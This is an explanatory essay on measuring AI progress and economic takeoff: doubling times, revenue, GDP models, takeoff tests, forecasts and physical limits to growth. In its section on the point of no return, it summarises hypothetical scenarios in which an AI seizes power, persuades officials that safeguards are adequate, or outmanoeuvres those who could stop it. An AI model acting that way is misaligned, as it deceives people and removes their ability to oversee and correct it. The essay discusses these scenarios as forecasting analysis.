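METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time for the best models' time horizons of 196 days from 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, but it is closer to six and a half, which means that time horizons grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year rather than 3.3.

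Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. Growth was much faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. By that measure, capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

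*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates, which scale up recent sales to a full year. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 |
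| Task length | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Task length | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Total AI computing power | one year | 8.7 months | 2.6 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | one year | 5.5 months | 4.6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate | 2024 | 7.6 months | 3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate | January–August 2026 | 4.4 months | 6.5 |

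The fastest of these figures are also the least secure. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the yearly factor since 2024 went from 10 to 17, with no change in what AI could do. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. (METR also describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the new tasks. The doubling time fell by about 20%, which makes the growth rate 26% higher.)

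Extrapolating from short periods is risky for revenue too. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July, doubling every two and a half months. By the end of October it was $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The growth from July to October implies a doubling time of nine and a half months, or 2.4-fold growth a year. Growth was uneven even within those three months. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a one-month surge, along with a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

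Some doubling times are obviously temporary. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month. At that pace, their use would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

### Why none of them is a doubling time of output

A longer time horizon doesn't mean more work done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. All thousand solutions would count towards economic output, but the time horizon would stay at one hour. A model's time horizon could also double without anyone using the model.

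Computing power is an input, so its effect on output depends on how people use it. Revenue is closer to output, but run rates exaggerate how much a company has sold. Anthropic's $81 billion run rate annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. The company recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and even if it sold at the October rate for the rest of the year, its total for the year would be about $53 billion.

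A dollar of AI revenue also doesn't necessarily add a dollar to GDP, which counts only final goods and services. When a law firm spends $1 million on AI, GDP doesn't rise unless the firm produces more or frees workers to produce something elsewhere. Revenue can also understate AI's contribution, since customers may gain far more than they pay.

Falling prices complicate the comparison further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If the amount of AI work doubles while its price halves, spending on it stays the same.

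Adoption rates cannot exceed 100%, so they cannot keep doubling. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics papers posted online in April 2026 acknowledged using AI, and 25% did in August. That share doubled about every six and a half weeks, but it can double only twice more. Only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

### How a small sector comes to dominate growth

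The effect of a fast sector on the whole economy depends on its share of output. If w is that share at the start of the year, f the sector's growth rate and g the growth rate of everything else, then

total growth = w × f + (1 − w) × g

Suppose a sector with 1% of output doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. In the first year, total growth is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 3%. The sector's share then nearly doubles each year, and so does its contribution to growth. The last two columns of the table show a sector that starts with 0.1% of output and triples every year.

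| Year | Share, if 1% at first and doubling | Total growth | Share, if 0.1% at first and tripling | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| 6 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| 7 | 36.5% | 37.7% | 39.3% | 79.9% |

The second case resembles AI today. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, which they put at around one-thousandth of the world economy. (With world output at about $120 trillion, it is nearer one six-hundredth.) They calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. (This holds for either fraction.) They call the calculation "not really a reasonable forecast" but a good way to see how fast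 the current growth is. In the third year of this tripling, total growth would still be only 3.7%, slower than world economic growth in the 1960s. Ordinary growth in the first few years is therefore weak evidence against much faster growth later.

Falling prices can make total growth much lower than the calculation predicts, even if the quantity of AI work keeps doubling, because statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending. If AI prices fell by 40% a year relative to everything else, spending on AI would rise by only 20% a year, and total growth in the sixth year would be 4.2% instead of 24%. If AI prices halved every year, total growth would never pass 3%. Computers' share of American business income fell in much the same way.

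### Would the sector keep its pace?

Robin Hanson has observed that processes growing much faster than the economy usually slow down as they approach its size. You and Bye describe how this could happen to AI companies. The easiest technical improvements run out, the products mature and most potential customers already have them. Growth might then fall from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and then to the 20–30% of today's large technology companies. If each of the first three stages lasted a year, the two companies' combined revenue would go from $105 billion to about $945 billion, still less than 1% of world output.

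Revenue has already followed this pattern once. After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, but it grew only threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the surge of 2026 may similarly reflect coding agents becoming widely useful in late 2025. Growth might slow again unless AI crosses another such threshold, for example by taking over office work outside programming. They add that growth from wider adoption slows significantly after a few years, while growth from better models can continue as long as the models improve.

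Paul Christiano's counterexample to Hanson is an automated sector, which wouldn't have to slow down as it grew. Most fast-growing industries depend on the rest of the economy for workers, materials and customers. A sector that made its own machines and used them to do its own work would depend much less on the rest of the economy.

Today's AI companies are a long way from this. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost 60 cents for each dollar of its $17 billion revenue. If the sector in the first case above had to buy 60 cents' worth of goods from the rest of the economy for each dollar it produced, then after 7.6 years it would need the rest of the economy's entire output, and it would have to slow down well before then. Cutting its purchases to 6 cents per dollar would only delay that point to 11 years.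 Christiano's example therefore needs a sector that can supply nearly all of its own inputs, because any input it can't make or replace, including work that only people can do, will eventually limit its growth.

### Barak's attempt to get from task length to GDP

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak tries to connect METR's trend to economic growth. He assumes that time horizons will keep doubling every six months. He tries to predict how quickly growth would become explosive once AI starts to raise it noticeably, but not when AI will start to do so.

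The first step is to convert task length into a share of work. Suppose half of an industry's tasks take a person more than a day, a quarter take more than two days and an eighth take more than four. Every doubling of the time horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI would go from doing half the tasks to 31 out of 32 in two years.

Barak calls this assumption "very rough and not really justified", and the result depends heavily on it. If the share of longer tasks fell with the square root of their length instead, the same change would take four years, and if it fell with the tenth root, twenty years. METR's data can't show which is right, because METR chose its tasks to test AI, not to represent what people do at work.

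The second step turns the share of automated tasks into productivity. Let ρ be the share that people still do and λ the productivity of AI on the others, compared with a person's. In the simplest version,

productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Even with infinitely productive AI, this can't exceed 1/ρ. Barak applies the same limit to whole industries. Automating all software work, about 2% of the economy, would raise GDP by 2%. Automating all cognitive work, which he puts at 30% or more, would raise it by about 43%, or 3.6% a year if spread over a decade. AI could add more by helping to discover new ideas.

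He also takes a condition for a tenfold rise in productivity from a more detailed model by Benjamin Jones, in which machines already do half the tasks at the start:

9 / [(2 − ρ)/√λ + 2ρ]² ≥ 10

Barak assumes λ rises tenfold a year, in line with falling AI prices, and considers different speeds for ρ. The table shows how long a tenfold gain takes under each formula, starting when ρ and λ are both 1.

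| Remaining tasks automated each year | Simplest version | Jones's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 9% | 24 years | 7.8 years |

The first row follows from METR's trend and the assumption about task lengths. Barak calls it "very aggressive and arguably unrealistic" and suggests that the second row may be more reasonable. But the second row's 9% doesn't come from METR's trend, so the more believable version doesn't depend on task length.

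Barak's other approach treats AI as extra workers. He assumes that output rises with the 0.6 power of the workforce, which is 160 million people in the United States. Ten million virtual workers would then raise GDP by about 4%, and fifty million by 18%. He starts by adding 100,000 in the first year. If the number added doubled every year, nearly all the growth would come at the end, as in the sector calculation. The first five years together would add 1.2% to GDP, while the tenth year alone would add 14%.

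Barak acknowledges that he ignores the time people need to adopt AI, and that automation over the past 80 years has been slow and steady, not exponential. Some other gaps between tests and real work may only delay his timetable. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 26 minutes at 80%. With a six-month doubling time, that difference amounts to a delay of 14 months.

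METR's own warnings are harder to convert into a delay. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't grade. METR bases task lengths on how long they take people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee would be. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so Barak's method would soon have to rely on task lengths that METR can't yet measure well.

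### Output, productivity and adoption in 2026

World economic growth hasn't sped up, and the World Bank expects only 2.5% in 2026. But AI sales are still too small to have changed that figure much. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate rose by $75 billion in the first eight months of the year. Even if all of that had been extra output, it would have added about 0.06 percentage points to world growth. AI could have had a larger effect by making its users more productive, but Chan and colleagues point out that success on tests doesn't always make users more productive.

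Spending on data centres and chips has a larger effect for now. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the US Council of Economic Advisers, finds that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, or about 0.65% over the half-year itself. This growth comes from building AI infrastructure, which counts as output even if nobody uses it. The lowest estimates of AI's effect, such as Acemoglu's 0.9–1.6% over ten years, concern the benefits of using AI, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.3%, although the report says that figure seems to rule them out. Investment also adds to growth only while spending keeps rising, so if it levelled off, even at a very high level, this contribution would disappear.

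AI use is spreading quickly by some measures, and Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Productivity usually responds much later. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. It therefore recommends watching research spending and the output of AI companies, which change sooner. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pass $300 billion by August 2027 to stay on a path of threefold growth.

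## Can doubling times tell a gradual AI takeoff from a sudden one?

Doubling times can show whether output sped up in stages or all at once, but AI might have its most important effects before output changes. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test of how sudden it is. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone built AI that could double output in a year, someone would build a weaker version that raised growth to perhaps 50%.

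How people should prepare depends on whether takeoff is sudden or gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a sudden takeoff might leave one developer in control, so getting the technical details right in advance would matter most. In a gradual takeoff, many new technologies would arrive one after another, and influence over governments and companies would matter more.

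### How the test works

Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before the first two-year doubling (41% a year). The longer period has to end before the shorter one starts. Otherwise a growing economy would always pass the test, because any four years that include a one-year doubling at least double output.

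The table shows two economies that start with 3% growth. In one, the growth rate doubles every year, and in the other, it rises tenfold.

| Year | Growth, if the rate doubles | Output at end of year | Growth, if the rate rises tenfold | Output at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.09 | 30% | 1.34 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.22 | 300% | 5.36 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.52 | | |
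| 5 | 48% | 2.24 | | |
| 6 | 96% | 4.40 | | |
| 7 | 192% | 12.8 | | |

If the growth rate doubles every year, output grows 2.2-fold over the four years from year 2 to year 5, before it first doubles within a single year in year 7, so takeoff is slow. If the growth rate rises tenfold every year, output doubles within year 3 after growing only 42% over the previous four years (counting two years of 3% growth before year 1), so takeoff is fast.

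A "slow" takeoff can therefore raise growth from 3% to 192% in six years. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people in this debate use the word to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff might well be over sooner.

The slow path in the table passes only narrowly. If the periods can start on any date instead of 1 January, its four-year doubling ends about three and a half months before its one-year doubling begins. The same path fails the eight-year version, because output doubles within years 5 and 6 after growing by only 71% in the previous eight years.

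If AI only restarted the historical acceleration that Kremer and Roodman model as hyperbolic growth, takeoff would easily count as slow under both versions. In their models, the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^B years, which is four or less as long as the exponent B is no more than 2. Kremer's B is 1 and Roodman's is 0.55.

### Has the world economy ever failed?

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a general version of the test to the past. It examines whether, each time world output doubled in n years, an earlier doubling that took 4n years or less had finished before those n years began. The researchers took output estimates from Wikipedia, most of them De Long's, and checked each date in the series.

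There are two apparent exceptions, in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. Records from before then are sparse, but at the pace of the previous 15,000 years, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The doubling between 1300 and 1600 was nearly a third exception. Output hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

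Both exceptions come from the early millennia of farming, and the industrial revolution passes the test. Roodman's series gives the same result. Output doubled in 33 years from 1871, and the previous doubling had taken 100 years, a ratio of only about three. The doubling that began in 4700 BCE took 1,300 years, after one that took 60,000.

A fast takeoff would therefore have a precedent in one of the two great accelerations of growth, but the data for that one are far weaker. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the study was "temporarily wrong", and the note is still there.

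### Gradual AI progress could still look sudden

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily and hardly affect total output until it was close to transforming the economy. Any small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy adds little to total output until it has become large. A long reply to the essay, evidently by Christiano, works out under what conditions steady progress would fail the test.

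Suppose AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to tripling it, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI had grown from about 1% of human output to 100%. That growth alone nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so takeoff is slow.

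If human output grows by 3% a year, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output growth of about 3.2-fold a year. If AI output grew fourfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI produced about half as much as people did, and total output would have risen by only 67% in the previous four years. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has been growing more than fourfold a year since 2025. But for takeoff to be fast in this model, AI output would have to keep growing about that fast until it was worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

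Christiano expects takeoff to be slower than in this model for several reasons. People and AI should produce more together than they would separately, so AI would raise output earlier. AI research needs computers as well as labour, and investment in AI can't keep growing as fast as it has. One critic answered that slow human steps would make the benefit of working together negligible, but added that a slow takeoff would be likely if this was wrong.

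The reply also gives a reason to expect a faster takeoff. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions.

### The decisive moment might come before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, rejects the test for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities, and the delay between gaining those abilities and seeing their effects might also differ. He sees no reason to expect the two to arrive together.

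He lists many ways the point of no return could come first. To speed up the world economy, AI might have to be cheaper than human workers in millions of jobs, but a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to control a political faction. New products need factories, and established companies and regulators can delay them for years. Seizing power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market. A dangerous system might not even need to seize power, if it could persuade officials that existing safeguards were good enough.

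Kokotajlo would instead judge a takeoff by conditions in the period before the first possible point of no return. It would be slower to the extent that:

- smaller failures gave people a chance to learn
- the most advanced AI systems differed from one another
- many people were worried about the risks
- several groups had advanced AI
- new technology had already made the world strange

He gives an example in which this definition and Christiano's give different answers. A government uses most of the country's computers to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might have stopped it, but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's definition, even though the outcome was settled almost at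 once.

As a historical precedent, Kokotajlo says that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before world growth had clearly accelerated. A commenter, apparently Christiano, disputes this in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was very high by earlier standards. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, while common estimates put the increase at about 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supports him less than he had thought. Spain suits his argument better than Britain does, because it conquered much of the Americas while its population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year.

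Christiano still expects growth to come first, partly because AI should shorten the time needed to develop products. Companies could then use a new system across the economy before anyone had built a much better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden takeoff, thinks regulation will keep growth ordinary until AI is powerful enough to get around it. Astral Codex Ten reports that he also argues progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know what to measure.

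### When some goods become almost free

Even if AI transformed production first, measured output might leave out much of the change. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods that AI can make cheaper, the price of everything else stays the same, and people buy the two kinds in fixed proportions. If the goods AI affects become ten times cheaper, people can buy 82% more of everything with the same money. If those goods become 10,000 times cheaper, people can buy just under twice as much. So even a 10,000-fold improvement within one year wouldn't count as a one-year doubling, because nearly all spending would then go on the goods that AI can't make cheaper.

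The problem shrinks if people buy far more of the goods that become cheap. If those goods kept half of all spending, output would rise 3.2-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second, as measured by an index that updates its weights as prices change. Official US statistics use this kind of index. The size of the distortion in the test therefore depends on how easily people substitute one good for another.

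### What output has in its favour

Governments publish output figures regularly, and people who otherwise disagree can agree in advance on which figures would distinguish a gradual takeoff from a sudden one. Kokotajlo admits that his definition has no precise criteria, but he would rather refine a vague definition of the right thing than use a precise definition of the wrong one.

A precise criterion lets people bet on whether growth will be explosive, as some did in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen will win the bet, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so the bet breaks even if their chance of winning is 20%. At 15% growth a year,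 output per person would double in five years, which is a little slower than Christiano's test requires.

The two sides will use official data to settle the bet. To close loopholes, they agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count, and to include only humans in the population. The bet can't settle Kokotajlo's objection, because someone who expects a catastrophe before growth accelerates has little use for the winnings.

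A broader set of economic measures could give earlier warning and still be checkable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares 12 such measures with what their behaviour up to 2019 would predict. In June it found "no decisive evidence of takeoff". Seven measures, including output and productivity growth, were neutral, and three gave mild evidence of takeoff. The other two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence. But both had been rising for years, and the method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence, so neither shows that AI has changed anything.

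### What forecasters expect

Christiano's test has been a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus for more than eight years. By April 2025, 221 people had answered Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) and gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. The forecast was still 57% that October. The forecast for the version with eight-year and two-year doublings was 61%, though only 45 people had answered Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022).

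These figures don't mean that a slow takeoff is likely by 2050. In October 2025, forecasters answering WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020) gave a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before then, up from 34% on Metaculus in December 2024. Nearly every fast takeoff would also include a four-year doubling, so 43% is roughly the chance of a slow or fast takeoff by 2050. Either the 57% includes takeoffs after 2050, or people are answering as if a takeoff were certain, or the two groups of forecasters disagree.

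Christiano has become less confident in a slow takeoff. He raised his probability of a fast one from 30% to 40–50% in his reply about AI and human output, written when AI revenue was still in the billions. But most of that probability was for takeoffs that would only just fail the test, and he put the chance of a really abrupt one below 10%. He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the answer unclear. AI revenue is now in the hundreds of billions at most.

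Kokotajlo once put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the ordinary sense and about 85% by Christiano's test. Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in April that his group, the AI Futures Project, was planning quarterly updates on when advanced AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. The group tracks what AI systems can do rather than economic output. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses both measures but distinguishes takeoff in AI's abilities from takeoff in its effects on the world.

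Forecasters expect a gap between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and a jump in world output. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), they predict when output will first be 25% above its previous peak, relative to AGI's arrival. In October 2025 the median answer was 3.4 years after AGI, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 1.6 years before it to 13.7 years after. Output may not speed up that much. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters gave a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in the 15 years after human-level AI. If growth never gets that high, output could take more than four years to double even with human-level AI, in which case Christiano's test would not apply.

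## How long could the economy keep doubling?

At 2% growth a year, the world economy couldn't keep doubling for much more than 8,000 years unless people could get unimaginable value out of every atom. At one doubling a year, it would reach that limit in less than 250 years. It would reach the limit of the energy available on Earth much sooner, after about 13 doublings, if energy use rises in step with output.

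### More economies than atoms

Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, assumes growth of 2% a year, which he considers a decent guess for countries that are already rich. After 8,200 years, output would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present level. This calculation is correct, and is equivalent to 234 doublings of 35 years each. Karnofsky estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind, and gets 5.4 × 10^69. Each atom would therefore have to support about six times the output of today's world economy.

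The count overstates the atoms available, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter and because nobody could reach most of the galaxy in 8,200 years even at the speed of light. But a more accurate count would barely change the result, since even a thousand times as many atoms would allow only ten more doublings, or 350 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's older version of the argument, in which he assumed a doubling every 15 years. At that rate, after 10,000 years each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

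Expanding into space wouldn't keep the economy doubling at a steady rate for long. Even if people spread outwards at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time. After 150 years it would be growing by 2% a year, and after 1,000 years by 0.3%.

At 30% annual growth, the 234 doublings would take 619 years. They would take 234 years at one doubling a year, and less than 20 years at one a month.

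So today's growth rate can't last forever. Karnofsky lists three alternatives: growth could fade, a catastrophe could end it, or it could speed up and reach the limits sooner. The limited number of atoms doesn't show which of these is most likely. He thinks a speed-up is more likely than a slowdown because growth has accelerated in the past, but that is a separate argument with weaker evidence. A slowdown could also be very gentle. If output rose each year by a fixed 2% of today's output, it would be 165 times its present level after 8,200 years, and there would still be plenty of atoms to support it.

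The argument also doesn't show that anything will change soon. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky describes a common reaction: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" He replies that a few thousand years is short compared with the billions of years the universe has existed. That makes our era unusual, but another three centuries of 2% growth would use up fewer than nine of the 234 doublings.

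### Could value grow without more matter?

A better song or medicine can be worth more without using more atoms, so some readers saw no reason why growth should stop. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that an economy could in principle reach the size in its title. This would happen if the market valued one person's experience at $10^85.

He then tries to show how good life would have to become. Suppose that the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy were a person who felt that way for a whole year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach this level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he overstates the number of seconds in a year by a factor of ten, but at this growth rate that changes the result by only 116 years.) After 1,200 more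 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be 20 billion times better still.

Karnofsky concedes that this isn't a mathematical proof. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter agrees that most people find several economies per atom absurd, but notes that this doesn't establish where the physical limit is. The commenter quotes Toby Ord on the conjecture that any region of space has only a finite number of distinguishable states. If that is true and value depends only on the physical state of the world, there must be a best state and a maximum value. But the maximum could be enormous, since even 234 switches have about 3 × 10^70 possible settings. Another commenter on the post, evidently David Manheim, thinks the physics of simulating human brains as efficiently as possible puts a fairly low ceiling on growth beyond 10,000 years.

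Karnofsky's argument is about growth in what people actually value. Officially measured growth also depends on prices and on how statisticians treat new goods, so it might continue for longer, but it would then be a less reliable guide to how well off people were.

### The nearer limit on energy

People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Matching all of that sunlight would take a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) puts present use at 18 terawatts (trillion watts) and estimates that solar panels covering all land could supply 6,000 terawatts, an increase of 8.4 doublings. Solar farms in space could collect over a billion times more sunlight than reaches Earth, which would allow another 30 doublings after the first 13.3. Karnofsky cites a calculation that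 energy use growing by 2.3% a year would equal the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

| Energy limit | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8.4 | 293 | 22 | 8 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13.3 | 465 | 35 | 13 |
| A billion times that, collected in space | 43 | 1,510 | 114 | 43 |
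| All the stars in the galaxy | 82 | 2,870 | 217 | 82 |

Other energy sources wouldn't remove the limit on Earth, because the heat they produce has to escape into space. If fusion reactors released as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the planet, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 86°C, even with no change in the greenhouse effect.

Output can grow faster than energy use. If output grew by 2% a year and energy use by 1%, energy use would take 926 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth, and output would double 26 times before then. But each unit of energy would have to produce about 9,000 times as much value as it does now. That may be possible in services, but probably not in heavy industry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so greater efficiency could only about double their output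 per unit of energy.

In an automated economy, energy use might even grow faster than measured output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) forecasts physical production and does not convert it into GDP, because machine-made goods would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value.

### How fast could industry copy itself?

If AI and robots did all the work, factories could build more factories without waiting for more workers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine automated factories that can build their own number again in two years. Three-quarters of them do so, while the rest make other goods. A hundred factories become 175 after two years and 306 after four. The doubling time is

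T = C × ln 2 / ln(1 + s)

where C is the time a factory takes to copy itself and s is the share of capacity used for copying. With C at two years and s at 75%, the number of factories doubles every 2.5 years, which is growth of 32% a year. If only half the capacity went into copying, doubling would take 3.4 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base the two years on construction times of one to three years for power plants and high-tech factories. Their fastest example is Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which they say took ten months, though *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives 168 days. But Tesla could buy steel and machinery from industries that already existed. For all of industry to double, those suppliers have to double too.

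Robots might multiply faster than factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a robot costs $100,000 to buy and $25,000 a year to run, and does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. It would earn back its price in just over five months. That calculation uses today's wages, which would fall as robots became abundant, and assumes there are enough factories for the robots to work in.

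Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, accounts for the whole supply chain using US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The principle is easiest to see in an economy with a single product that reinvests everything:

g = (1 − a − d) / b

Here g is the continuous growth rate. For each dollar of yearly output, a is the cost of materials and energy, d is the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and b is the value of the equipment and buildings needed. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, g is 0.8 a year and output doubles in about ten months. Binder solves the same problem for 400 industries at once, including robots and computing.

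He estimates that with 2017 American production methods, the economy could double every 1.2 years if factories run at emergency levels, or every nine months if they never stop. These figures allow for construction delays, poorer ores and the cost of replacing fossil fuels. In his examples where people also consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

Forethought's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), gives the headline result as roughly annual doubling. Someone who reposted the interview wrote that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but "very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because Binder starts by assuming that machines can do all the work in industry.

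### What would slow it down

The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at that pace straight away. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates that if people reinvested half of all output and new equipment took six months to start operating, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again.

Construction delays matter more when growth is fast, because a half-built factory ties up materials that could have been producing something. In the one-product formula, a delay of L years multiplies b by e^(gL). A half-year delay would lengthen the ten-month doubling time to 14 months, and a two-year delay to 22 months. Most factories take one to two years to build, but builders add the materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time.

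Copper is the metal most likely to run short. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large, a little over three doublings away, would have to use ore containing about 0.15% copper, and that mining each tonne would take 3.3 times as much equipment. This would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

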